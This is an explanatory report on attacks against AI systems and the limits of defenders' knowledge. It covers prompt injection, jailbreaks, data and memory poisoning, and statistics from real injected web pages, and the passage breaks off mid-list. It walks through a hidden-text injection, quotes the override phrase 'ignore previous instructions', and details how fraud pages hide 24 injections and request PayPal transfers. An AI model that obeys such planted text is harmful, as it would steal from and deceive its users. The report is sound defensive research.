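# Do defenders understand how attackers manipulate AI systems?

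## How can an AI system be manipulated, and who tries to do it?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack systems that learn from data and how to defend them. In this field, an attacker is anyone who tries to make an AI system act against the interests of the organisation that runs it, the person who uses it or a third party. Defenders are the people responsible for preventing or noticing this: the developers who train models, the operators who run products built on them (often on a model that another company made), security firms, academic researchers and public bodies. The subject is older than chatbots, and researchers had shown how to fool spam filters by 2004. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted to one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

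Defenders have written many papers, but most describe attacks that researchers devised, and criminals seldom publish theirs. We therefore can't judge whether defenders know what attackers know by how much defenders have written. Answering that question takes some background on how AI systems work and who can watch them.

### What a model receives

A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots and most AI agents, takes in a sequence of text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a working product, this text comes from several sources. The operator's developers write the system prompt, which comes first and sets out the job, tone and limits. The user's message follows. In many products, software then searches the web or a company's files and adds passages that look relevant, called retrieved content. An agent, a system that acts through tools such as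 a browser, a mailbox or a command line, also adds tool results. When the model's output names a tool, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues from there.

The model receives these parts as one stream, even though the people who built the product give them very different levels of authority. Formatting can mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a web page, but no mechanism enforces the ranking. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions arrive through the same channel, which lets somebody who controls the data issue instructions.

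They briefly liken the flaw to SQL injection, one of the oldest problems in web security. In December 2025, David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous. He is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's adviser on digital security, and had noticed experienced web security people applying the wrong lesson from SQL injection to prompt injection.

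David C concludes that prompt injection may never have as complete a fix as SQL injection, an attack on programs that query databases in the language SQL. If a website builds a query by inserting a visitor's input into a command, the visitor can type text that the database treats as part of the command, and so read or alter records. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with blanks in it and the values for the blanks separately. The database engine handles commands and values differently, so it never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

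The "may" is worth keeping because he is making a forecast about a technology that is still changing, and nobody has proved it. There is no proof on the other side either. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers expect, and that people adopt most defences because they seem to work in practice.

The disagreement matters to operators because one who takes the SQL analogy literally will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, or buy a product sold as one. David C would rather operators think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. Training, detection and clear marking of untrusted text all make this less likely. Filters that block known phrases help less, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.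 The remaining defence is to limit what the model can do. He also notes that SQL injection peaked around 2010, and that it took a decade of breaches to bring in safer defaults.

### Two catalogues of attacks

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the current edition in March 2025. It separates predictive systems, which classify or score things, from generative ones, which produce text or images. It sorts attacks on each type by stage (training or use), by the attacker's access and knowledge, and by goal. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, alter its output or extract private information. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, getting output that the owner has forbidden.

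MITRE is a US non-profit research organisation, and security teams widely use its ATT&CK catalogue to describe how intruders move through ordinary computer networks. Its newer catalogue, *ATLAS* (2026), covers attacks on AI systems. ATLAS is organised by the stages of an attack, with sixteen tactics, from reconnaissance to impact, and specific techniques under them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with sixteen companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and that MITRE now issues updates monthly.

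ATLAS labels the maturity of each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. These labels are some guide to what attackers actually do, with jailbreaks labeled Realized and the abuse of an agent's tools only Demonstrated. But some labels evidently lag behind the evidence. The July 2026 version labels deepfake-assisted phishing Feasible, although the entry cites a reported $25 million theft from the engineering firm Arup.

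### The routes of attack

The oldest way to manipulate an AI system is an evasion attack, which alters an input so that a classifier puts it in the wrong category. Researchers have stuck black and white stickers on road signs so that a vision model misread them. They usually find such alterations by mathematical optimisation, but real attackers may not use it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as deliberate evasions. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation.

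A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to do what its safety training or rules forbid. A user whose request was refused might ask again in a language that is rare in the safety training. Vassilev and colleagues explain this as a mismatch, because the model learned to understand the language but not to refuse in it. The user might also wrap the request in a story whose hero needs the answer, which puts the model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its training to refuse. MITRE also uses "jailbreak" for downloading a model and editing its internal parameters until it stops refusing.

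Prompt injection targets the instructions that an operator has built around a model. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might get a shop's chatbot to break its rule against offering discounts by typing that the rule has lapsed and everyone now gets half off. Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, and many writers use the two terms loosely, but it is useful to distinguish them by whose rules the attacker is trying to get around.

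In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the system will read later, so that it follows them instead of its user's, and he never has to use the system himself. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The victim is the recruiter, who has typed nothing unusual, as is typical in these attacks. This makes the attack harder to notice than one in which the attacker has an account and leaves a history.

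Poisoning works earlier, on what the system learns or remembers. Developers gather training data from the open web, and some datasets are lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and put new content there, which the next developer to download the dataset will collect. This can create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a phrase that switches off a model's refusals. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoning a fairly small share of the data was enough. Attackers can also poison the notes that some assistants keep between conversations, which are a smaller target than training data. MITRE's definition of *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers instructions or preferences that an attacker gets into an agent's memory. For instance, a document might induce an assistant to note that its user always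 prefers a certain supplier, which would bias every later recommendation.

Another method is probing, in which the attacker questions a system to learn its rules and tools. A user may simply ask a chatbot to repeat the whole conversation so far, including the system prompt. In tests that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of system prompts with some models. Probing does little damage by itself, but an attacker who knows an agent's tools and instructions can write a much better injection.

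### One injection, step by step

Take a harmless case. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page about bicycle repair. The page's owner, for a joke, has added a line in white letters on a white background which tells any AI to include a recipe for flan. (The flan comes from Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks.)

1. The agent's software joins the operator's instructions to the user's request and sends both to the model.
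2. The model's output calls for the browsing tool, with the address of the page.
3. The software fetches the page, strips out the layout and appends the text to the sequence. The colour of the letters is gone by now, so the hidden line looks like any other.
4. The model continues from the whole sequence. It may treat the line as part of the page, in which case the user gets a summary of bicycle repair, perhaps with a remark that the page contains an odd instruction. Or it may treat the line as an order, and the summary ends with eggs, milk and caramel.

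Which of these happens depends on the model's training, the wording of the line and partly on chance. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts (or, in some studies, of targets) on which an attack works. Unit 42's article opens with a visible request that AI agents not follow the commands in it. If that request has any effect, it works by the same mechanism as the flan example.

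The joke stays a joke only because this agent can do nothing but answer. Give it more powers and leave the trick the same:

| What the agent may do | What a hidden line could cause |
|---|---|
| Answer the user | An irrelevant or slanted summary |
| Read and send the user's email | Private messages forwarded to the attacker, or the attacker's message sent on to every contact |
| Make payments | A transfer that the user never asked for |
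| Run commands on a computer | Deleted files |

Vassilev and colleagues describe the email attacks, which come from research, while Unit 42 found web pages that attempt the payments and the deletions. David C advises assuming that whoever writes the text an agent reads can use the agent's tools directly. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the powers one would give a stranger. This rule is hard to follow because an assistant is much less useful if it can't act on the mail it has just read.

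### Who attacks, and with what

Pranksters need only a website to plant lines like the one about flan. Marketers want AI assistants to recommend their business over a competitor's, and job applicants want AI systems to score them higher. When Google searched an archive of public web pages for injections, it found mostly ones like these, along with attempts by site owners to keep AI systems out.

Fraudsters manipulate AI systems to get money, and their tools can be simple. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition checks for US unemployment benefits, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, held up pictures of somebody else, or used deepfakes. US prosecutors later described a man who used several wigs to help get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

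Organised criminal groups can also have specialists and a budget for accounts and tools. States can also spend longer on an attack and pursue goals, such as espionage, that don't have to make a profit. Both also try to use models themselves to help attack someone else, and for that they need jailbreaks more than injections.

An attacker's access is a better guide to their methods than their aims, which predict methods only loosely. An attacker may have an account for querying the system, control over something the system will read, influence over its training data, or a copy of the model itself. The first two cost almost nothing, and the last can be free because some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Attacks that work on a downloaded model sometimes also work on closed commercial ones, so an attacker can develop an attack offline and have it nearly finished before trying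 it on the real target. MITRE similarly says that defenders have trouble countering preparatory work that attackers do offline.

### Who can see what

No defender sees all of this, largely because different organisations often gather the data, train the model, host it and build products on it.

A developer that hosts its own model can log the prompts and outputs that pass through its service, including injected text. But it may be unable to tell that a payment the agent later made was fraudulent, and it cannot see what happens on copies that other people run on their own machines. The operator can more easily see the payment and hear the customer's complaint, but only for its own system and only if it keeps records. David C advises operators to log the model's tool use and, where possible, its full input and output. He reasons that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works,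 so a series of failed tool calls could be the first sign of one.

Outsiders have only public evidence, such as web pages, forum posts and incidents that someone chose to disclose. Even Google, when it searched the web as an outsider, could not cover most social media because the archive it used skips sites that require a login. Security firms sit somewhere in between because they have telemetry, the data their products automatically collect from customers. Even with telemetry, defenders have little visibility into which techniques succeed, so Unit 42 graded the injections it found by what the attacker wanted.

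Google both develops and operates Gemini in its Workspace office products, so it is about as well placed as anyone to learn of attacks on it. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources from which the company learns of new attacks there: red teams, who attack the product with permission; automated programs that do the same; outside researchers, who report weaknesses for a reward; and staff who follow public disclosures. The list does not include logs of live attacks, though Google presumably searches those too. All four sources depend on somebody looking for a weakness and then reporting it, so they will miss an attacker who keeps a working method private and uses it sparingly, unless a defender independently finds the same method.

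## What would a gap in defenders' knowledge look like?

Defenders can be ignorant about attacks in four ways, and each calls for different evidence. Suppose criminals have found a way to word invoices that makes a company's accounts agent change a supplier's bank details. Defenders may not know the trick exists. A researcher may have published it, but nobody can tell whether criminals send ten of these invoices a month or ten thousand. Defenders may be able to count the invoices but not know how many led to a payment. Or the security team at one bank may have understood the trick for a year while the agent's developer has never heard of it.

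A defender may not know that a technique exists, how often attackers use it, how often it works, or what other defenders already know. Defenders discover unknown techniques through research or luck. To measure how often attackers use a technique, they need a fair sample of attempts. To measure how often it works, they need records of what happened afterwards. Most outsiders have no such records, which is why Unit 42 graded the injections it found by intent. Defenders can learn what others know just by talking to them, if both companies' lawyers allow it.

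### Three sets of techniques

Whether a gap exists is the easiest question to state exactly. Let A be the set of techniques that attackers have, D the set that at least one defender knows, and S the set that the defences in deployed systems stop. "Stop" needs a threshold, because most defences against manipulation only reduce how often attacks succeed. For example, a defence could count as stopping a technique if fewer than one attempt in a thousand gets through.

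S can extend beyond D. If the accounts agent can't change bank details until a person has phoned the supplier, it is safe even from wordings no defender has thought of. Limiting what a model can do, as David C advises, is therefore one of the few defences that don't depend on knowing the attack.

| Where the technique lies | What that means | What sign it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| In A only | Attackers can use it, and no defender knows of it | An incident that matches nothing in the catalogues |
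| In A and S, outside D | A general limit happens to stop it | Failed or blocked actions in the logs that nobody can explain |
| In A and D, outside S | Defenders know it and it still works | One incident after another from a familiar technique |
| In A, D and S | Defenders know it and stop it | Blocked attempts that staff recognise |
| In D, outside A | Only researchers have it | Papers and demonstrations, but no incidents |

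The last of these signs is the least reliable, since a lack of reported incidents could also mean that incidents went unnoticed. Google found little use of published techniques on the public web, but we can't infer from this what attackers could do if they wanted to.

When people talk of a gap, they usually mean the techniques in A alone. The best evidence of one is a technique that defenders first learn about from an incident. The equivalent in software security is a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) suggests that zero-days aren't rare. The same post reports that attackers have most success with a flaw within two years after its disclosure, and less as more owners install the fix. So a good deal of the damage comes from flaws in both A and D that too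 few owners have fixed.

An incident can also show how long a gap lasted. Once defenders know about a technique, they can search any surviving logs for earlier uses of it.

Lillian Ablon drew a similar picture for software flaws in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 talk on her study with Andy Bogart at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Her three circles hold the flaws that governments, their contractors and private researchers keep to themselves, the flaws that their adversaries keep, and the flaws that are public knowledge. She called the overlap between the groups "a big unknown". The overlap matters when a government has to decide whether to tell a software maker about a secret flaw. If adversaries probably have the flaw too, telling the maker protects a lot and gives up little. A developer deciding whether to publish a jailbreak has a similar problem, because publishing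 it helps only the attackers who didn't already have it.

Even a small gap can be serious. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites earlier work on why, to prevent even a single break-in, a defender must work much harder than a dedicated attacker. It also cites an argument that testing a large system soon brings diminishing returns once the obvious bugs are gone.

D includes every technique that at least one defender anywhere knows about. A particular operator's gap is A minus what that operator knows, which may be much larger than A minus D. This sort of ignorance shows up when two teams report the same technique, each believing it to be new. Such duplicates are needed to estimate how many techniques nobody has found, even though they look like wasted effort.

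### Estimating what nobody has found

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested that security researchers estimate the number of software flaws with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of frogs in a pond without catching them all. In his example, someone catches 41 frogs, marks them and lets them go. A week later the same person catches 62 frogs, six of them marked. If the same share of all the frogs in the pond is marked, the pond holds 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424 frogs. This formula is called the Lincoln index. Geer prefers a version that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 377.

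Now take techniques instead of frogs, with invented numbers. One red team attacks an agent and finds 40 techniques that work. Another team, working separately, finds 30, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The first team thus found 12 of the other team's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of everything there is to find, then its 40 techniques are 40% of the total:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

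Between them the teams know 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 techniques, which leaves 42 that neither has found. (Geer's version gives a total of about 97, and 39 unfound.)

The method works only if every frog is equally likely to end up in the net, marking a frog doesn't change its behaviour, marked frogs mix back into the pond and the population stays the same between catches. Attack techniques violate most of these assumptions. Red teamers read the same papers, take the same courses and use the same tools, so they tend to find the same things. Suppose this raises the overlap from 12 to 20. We divide by the overlap, so the estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams now know 50 techniques between them, so only 10 appear to be missing, even though the agent is as weak as before.

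Uneven difficulty has the same effect, even if the teams have nothing in common. Suppose 250 techniques work on the agent, 50 of them easy to find and 200 hard. One team finds 30 easy and 10 hard ones, and the other finds 20 easy and 10 hard ones. By chance, they should share 30 × 20 / 50 = 12 easy techniques and 10 × 10 / 200 = 0.5 hard ones. These lists are almost the same as the ones we started with, and the formula again gives about 100. But about 190 of the 250 techniques are missing from both lists, compared with the 40 or so that the formula would suggest.

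In the extreme case, there is a technique that neither team could ever find, perhaps because it depends on a stolen copy of the model. That technique would be on neither list, so it would add nothing to the estimate. Geer makes the related point that the most skilled finders of software flaws don't disclose what they find.

The estimate can also be too high if the teams overlap less because they divide up the work, or because a bounty pays only for new findings and each team avoids areas the other has covered. Shared habits are probably a more common problem, though, so it seems safest to treat a capture-recapture figure for attack techniques as a minimum.

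Geer describes a partial remedy from a 1993 study of design reviews at Bell Labs, which is to sort the flaws by difficulty and estimate each group separately. In the example above, this would give the right number of easy techniques (30 × 20 / 12 = 50). It would not work for the hard ones, because the method needs some overlap in each group and the teams would share at most one hard technique. For a first attempt, Geer suggests running three or more independent penetration tests against the same target.

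Developers collect data of roughly the right kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a public test of Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, records 113 jailbreak reports submitted through the bounty platform HackerOne. These may not represent 113 techniques, because participants could resubmit and several might have described the same trick. Someone would have to sort the reports by technique and by finder before calculating an overlap.

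How broadly that sorting defines a technique can determine the answer in advance. Suppose two people each wrap a forbidden request in a story. Treating all such stories as one technique gives a large overlap and a small estimated total, while counting every wording separately gives almost no overlap and pushes the estimate towards infinity.

There may be no total number of flaws to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, used the theory of computing to examine the belief that undiscovered software flaws are few enough to find and remove. He found little support for it, and no reason to doubt that the supply is "essentially unlimited in practice". He recommends focusing on distributing fixes quickly and building resilient systems. His argument seems at least as strong for language models, which accept any text. Models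 also change often, and *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) includes a warning that the Lincoln index may be of little use when developers are changing the code quickly.

### How often the next attack will be new

A defender can estimate how likely the next successful attack is to use an unrecorded technique without knowing the total number of techniques. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of techniques seen exactly once divided by the number of recorded attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a defender has recorded 200 successful attacks, and that 10 of them each used a technique that appears only once in the records. The estimated chance that the next successful attack uses a new technique is then 10 / 200, or 5%.

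This works because each attack in the file can be treated as if it were new and checked against the other 199. For 10 of the 200 attacks, none of the others use the same technique, so a defender who had only the rest of the file would have been surprised 5% of the time. The next attack should be a surprise about as often.

The 5% is a share of attacks, so we can't infer from it how many techniques are missing. It could come from one unknown technique in moderate use or from a thousand very rare ones.

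*STADS* (2018) applies the same estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to software to see what breaks. In its running example, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs on an image library in twelve hours. It had taken 447 paths through the code exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day, it had tried 124.8 million inputs and taken only 95 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance had dropped below one in a million.

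The time since the last discovery, the obvious alternative, was nearly useless as a measure in the fuzzing example, where it sometimes changed by four orders of magnitude in seconds. A security team that relaxes because it has seen nothing new for a month is relying on much the same measure.

Defenders can also roughly estimate the number of missing techniques from the rare ones. *STADS* uses Chao1, a formula from ecology that squares the number of items seen once and divides the result by twice the number seen twice. If our defender's file had 10 techniques that appear once and 5 that appear twice, about 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 techniques would be missing.

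All this assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones. A related forecast, made ten minutes into the fuzzing run, put coverage of the program's statements at 71.7% at fifteen minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. *STADS* attributes the jump to adaptive sampling, meaning that the fuzzer changes what it tries as it runs. Human attackers adapt too. If the operator blocks the most common techniques in the file, attackers who relied on them will try something else, and the old 200 attacks will be a poor guide to the next 200. The file also contains only successes that somebody noticed, so the 5% applies only to the next noticed success. A defender would need other evidence to extend it to unnoticed ones.

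### Secrecy and rediscovery in software

Researchers have compared a private stock of software attacks with public knowledge. Ablon and Bogart obtained data from 2002 to 2016 on 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The data came from a private research group that they call BUSBY and treat as a stand-in for a nation state. They checked how many of the group's secret flaws other people had independently found and made public.

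By Ablon's figures, outsiders found and disclosed only 0.87% of the stock in a typical 90-day period and 5.7% in a typical year, but 40% over the full 14 years. The average secret lasted 6.9 years, although about a quarter lasted less than 18 months. These measurements show that, in software, a capable group can keep a good number of working attacks from public knowledge for years.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, asked how often separate parties report the same flaw. They examined 2,679 records, almost all of high or critical severity, from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. Of the flaws, 12.7% had been reported by at least two parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL had only two duplicates in 57. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month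 of the first report.

Herr and colleagues think their figures are probably too low. They could count a duplicate only if it arrived between the first report and the public fix, because few people report a flaw after that. Poor record-keeping also hid some duplicates. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's own records credit only one of them.

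One rate may be so much higher than the other because the two studies started with different kinds of flaws. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that a skilled group had chosen to keep secret, which may have been harder to find than the average bug. Herr and colleagues started with flaws that people had already reported in popular software with bug bounties. They also doubt that those people worked fully independently, since anyone who sees a well-known researcher publish several flaws in one component will know where to look next. This is the shared-training problem again, and it makes rediscovery look more common than it would be among people who didn't know of each other's work.

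It's also unclear how rediscovery relates to severity. Herr and colleagues cite figures from the bounty company Bugcrowd, where 16.9% of the most severe flaws had duplicates, against 28.1% in the next tier down. But *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that in Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox, people rediscovered severe flaws more often than other flaws. This may be because severe flaws earn larger rewards.

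Neither study measured how much one secret stock overlaps with another, which is what we would most like to know. Ablon said that comparing several private collections would have been ideal, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised the same limitation. (The VEP is the process by which the US government decides whether to disclose the flaws it holds.) A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers provided a little evidence when it published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. The leak included five serious flaws, only one of which had already turned up in use and been fixed. Herr and colleagues mention this 20% but advise scepticism, because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock leaked.

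None of these rates is a reliable guide to attacks on AI systems. A software flaw is in a particular piece of code, so an analyst can usually tell whether two reports describe the same one, but jailbreaks and injections have no such natural boundary. A software flaw also usually has a fix, which removes it from every system whose owner installs the update. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, so a technique can be public for years and still work some of the time. A technique can also stop working without anyone else discovering it, if the developer happens to train a new model that responds differently. In the RAND data, a secret flaw's life ended mainly when the flaw became public, but for a jailbreak, becoming public and ceasing to work would be separate events. A flaw in Firefox is normally no use against Chrome, while an attack on one language model sometimes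 works on another company's, so a single secret may expose more systems.

AI may be changing the software rates. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested AI agents on mobile apps using a list of 24 reference flaws, one already public and 23 that the researchers had reported themselves. The agents found 19. Because one team assembled the list, it may favour flaws that such tools can find. Still, if attackers and defenders run similar agents on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and the easier ones won't stay secret as long. Their lists would also overlap more, so a capture-recapture estimate would be even further below the true total.

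### Attacks that only researchers use

Defenders can also know a lot about attacks that hardly anyone carries out. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that this had happened in adversarial machine learning. A gradient measures how each small change to an input would shift the model's output. Researchers use it to find a slight alteration that fools the model, such as a faint pattern over a photograph. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, real attackers instead guess, use tricks they know from experience and stop when something works.

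A review of all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning models at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 found that 89% considered only neural networks and 63% ran their tests on images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers are a daily problem, and 20% experimented on a real system. More than a quarter never mentioned costs, though in industry costs seemed to decide everything. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why he should prioritize attacks on machine-learning models when plenty of more common attacks were already evading detection.

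Three case studies support the argument, and each has a different weakness.

The first comes from Facebook, whose parent company employed one of the co-authors. Research papers tend to assume a single classifier that blocks or allows a post and lets the attacker see the result. Facebook had four layers, which checked whether a script was acting, whether the account was fake or stolen, whether it behaved like a spammer, and finally what the post contained. A blocked spammer typically couldn't tell which layer had caught him. This is a good reason to think that fooling the content classifier alone achieves little, but it is an insider's description of the system and includes no count of the attacks that got through.

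The phishing study that Vassilev and colleagues cite is also from this paper. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. Two of the co-authors picked the study's 100 apparent evasions from 9,174 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain that month, all linked to the 40 most-imitated domains. Phishers have used tricks like blurring a logo to get past text-reading software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't be certain that none of the attackers used gradients, and that the only sure way to find out would be to ask the attacker.

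The study's sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about. A really good evasion would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no such page could have reached the two reviewers. The reviewers also judged the screenshots by eye, and researchers often design gradient-based changes so that people won't see them. The study is therefore strong evidence that crude evasion was common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated evasion was rare.

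The last case is a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors while keeping the pages' appearance. Four teams beat every detector on every page. The winners sent the detectors only 320 queries, and the fourth-placed team sent 9,982. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure how much effort an attack takes, and by that measure the winning attack took very little. But the winners were two specialists who made their last submission on day 42, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, had finished by day 12 with 608 queries. Success depended mostly on expertise in how web pages work. The scoring rule also gave contestants a reason to save queries, which a criminal would not have had if nobody was counting them.

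Simple attacks may dominate the record because they are enough. A phisher who can get through by blurring a logo has no reason to learn mathematical methods, and Berlin's remark fits this explanation. Another possible explanation is that only simple attacks get noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". We would expect so few results if such attacks were rare, but equally if victims didn't recognise them or reported them in other words.

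Defenders could test which explanation is right by taking phishing pages that the detector confidently passed and victims later reported, and checking them for alterations both by eye and with forensic tools. If simple attacks suffice, these pages should show the same blurred logos, or no evasion at all. Defenders could also block the simple tricks and track losses from fraud. If losses fall and then rise again as new methods appear in the logs, the simple tricks had been enough. If losses hardly change, something else had been getting through. Both explanations could be partly true, and the answer may well differ between phishing crews and intelligence agencies.

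The 2022 paper was about classifiers, and its findings are best treated as history. Its economic reasoning still applies, but the effort that attacks require has changed. An attacker can manipulate a chatbot in plain English, trying many variations without any mathematics. Someone who does use gradients on a downloaded model needs to do it only once, and can then pass the resulting text to people who don't know how it was made. AI agents can also do some of the skilled searching that used to take a specialist weeks. As elaborate attacks get easier, fewer attackers will have a reason to avoid them, and defenders can't rely on counts from 2022 to know what attackers use now.

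## What are attackers planting on the web for AI agents to read?

Public web pages are the easiest place to look for indirect prompt injections, because attackers have to put them where researchers can read them too. Several teams published their findings in the first seven months of 2026. Most of the injections they found were crude, and many were jokes or attempts to keep AI systems away from a site, but a few tried to take money.

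### Counting the injections

In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. Searching the archive for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" mostly turns up articles about prompt injection. Google therefore had software pick out pages with known phrases, then had its Gemini model classify the suspicious text as related to the page's subject or out of place, and finally had people check the results.

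Google reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but published no totals, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. The increase is some evidence of growing interest, but it doesn't show how common malicious pages are.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website). They looked for 3,963 phrases, collected from published attacks and expanded by swapping in synonyms, and found 27,860 matches. After two reviewers checked the matches, 12,075 injections remained, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

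Site operators had put 81% of these injections on their own sites, where one server setting can add the same line to thousands of pages. Another 18% were in material that sites publish for others, such as job advertisements. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and other user posts. This small number is mildly reassuring, because an outsider would have to use comments to reach the visitors of a site they don't control.

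The same team added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the collection to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, while 144 templates appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next injection would use a new template is therefore 144 / 15,387, or just under 1%. The true chance is probably several times higher, because a thousand copies on one site reflect a single decision by one operator. The estimate also covers only injections that the 3,963 phrases could catch.

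### What the planted text is for

Google found many pranks, including hidden instructions for AI assistants to change their tone. Some website authors wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to promote their business. One promotional text was so intricate that Google thought a marketing program had generated it. Site owners also tried to drive AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example it gave was a website author's experiment. Several sites contained commands for AI assistants to delete their users' files, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

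Khodayari and colleagues found a similar mix, and their counts show how rare theft was. An injection could fall into more than one category:

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce garbage, such as random numbers | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Forbid reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word | 3,096 | 245 |
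| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run a destructive or disruptive command | 157 | 24 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

They classify garbage as offensive and the next two purposes as defensive. The first classification is debatable, since a site owner who feeds random numbers to a program copying his site may well consider it self-defence. Most of the text was aimed at such programs, so the numbers reflect a dispute over copying web content more than widespread crime.

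It is hard to judge intent from a line of text. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten pages that the security company Forcepoint found by April 2026 by watching for four phrases. He describes attempts at fraud, destruction and the theft of access keys. But one hidden text instructs AI systems to write a poem about corn, another instructs them to repeat the word "cows", and a third is labelled "AI funnies". The text requesting a secret key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag". Players look for a flag in hacking contests, so this page may belong to a puzzle.

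Sewani takes one of the ten more seriously because its hidden comment gives a PayPal address, an amount of $5,000 and the buttons to press. He concludes that the author meant it for immediate use. It might equally be a joke, since a thief would be more likely to go unnoticed by taking a smaller sum.

Unit 42 had already reported the same site in March. It grades injections by intent, so it rates a hidden comment telling an agent to delete its database as critical, however unlikely any agent is to obey. Of the injections in its telemetry, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past an AI content moderator. Unit 42 gives no totals either. The three shares are very close to 6, 3 and 2 out of 21, so the sample may be small, though a larger one could produce the same shares.

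### Pages that try to take money

The clearest attempt at fraud in Unit 42's collection is a page selling "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its author expected an AI system to review the advertisement and hid 24 injections in the page to get it approved. Some were in zero-size text or placed far off the screen. Others used look-alike letters from other alphabets, or encoded text that a script would decode after a delay, when a security scan might already have finished. The author also repeated the instruction in French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew.

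The repetition makes sense for an attacker who can't see how the reviewing system works, because only one of the 24 has to reach the model intact. Unit 42 counted 22 techniques across all its detections. It knew of no confirmed case of such an attack beating an ad-checking system in use.

In Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, the security company's researchers described two campaigns. One is a trap for agents that help programmers:

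1. The attacker invents a software library and fills a website with search terms about installing it and fixing its errors.
2. An agent looking for help with the library finds the site.
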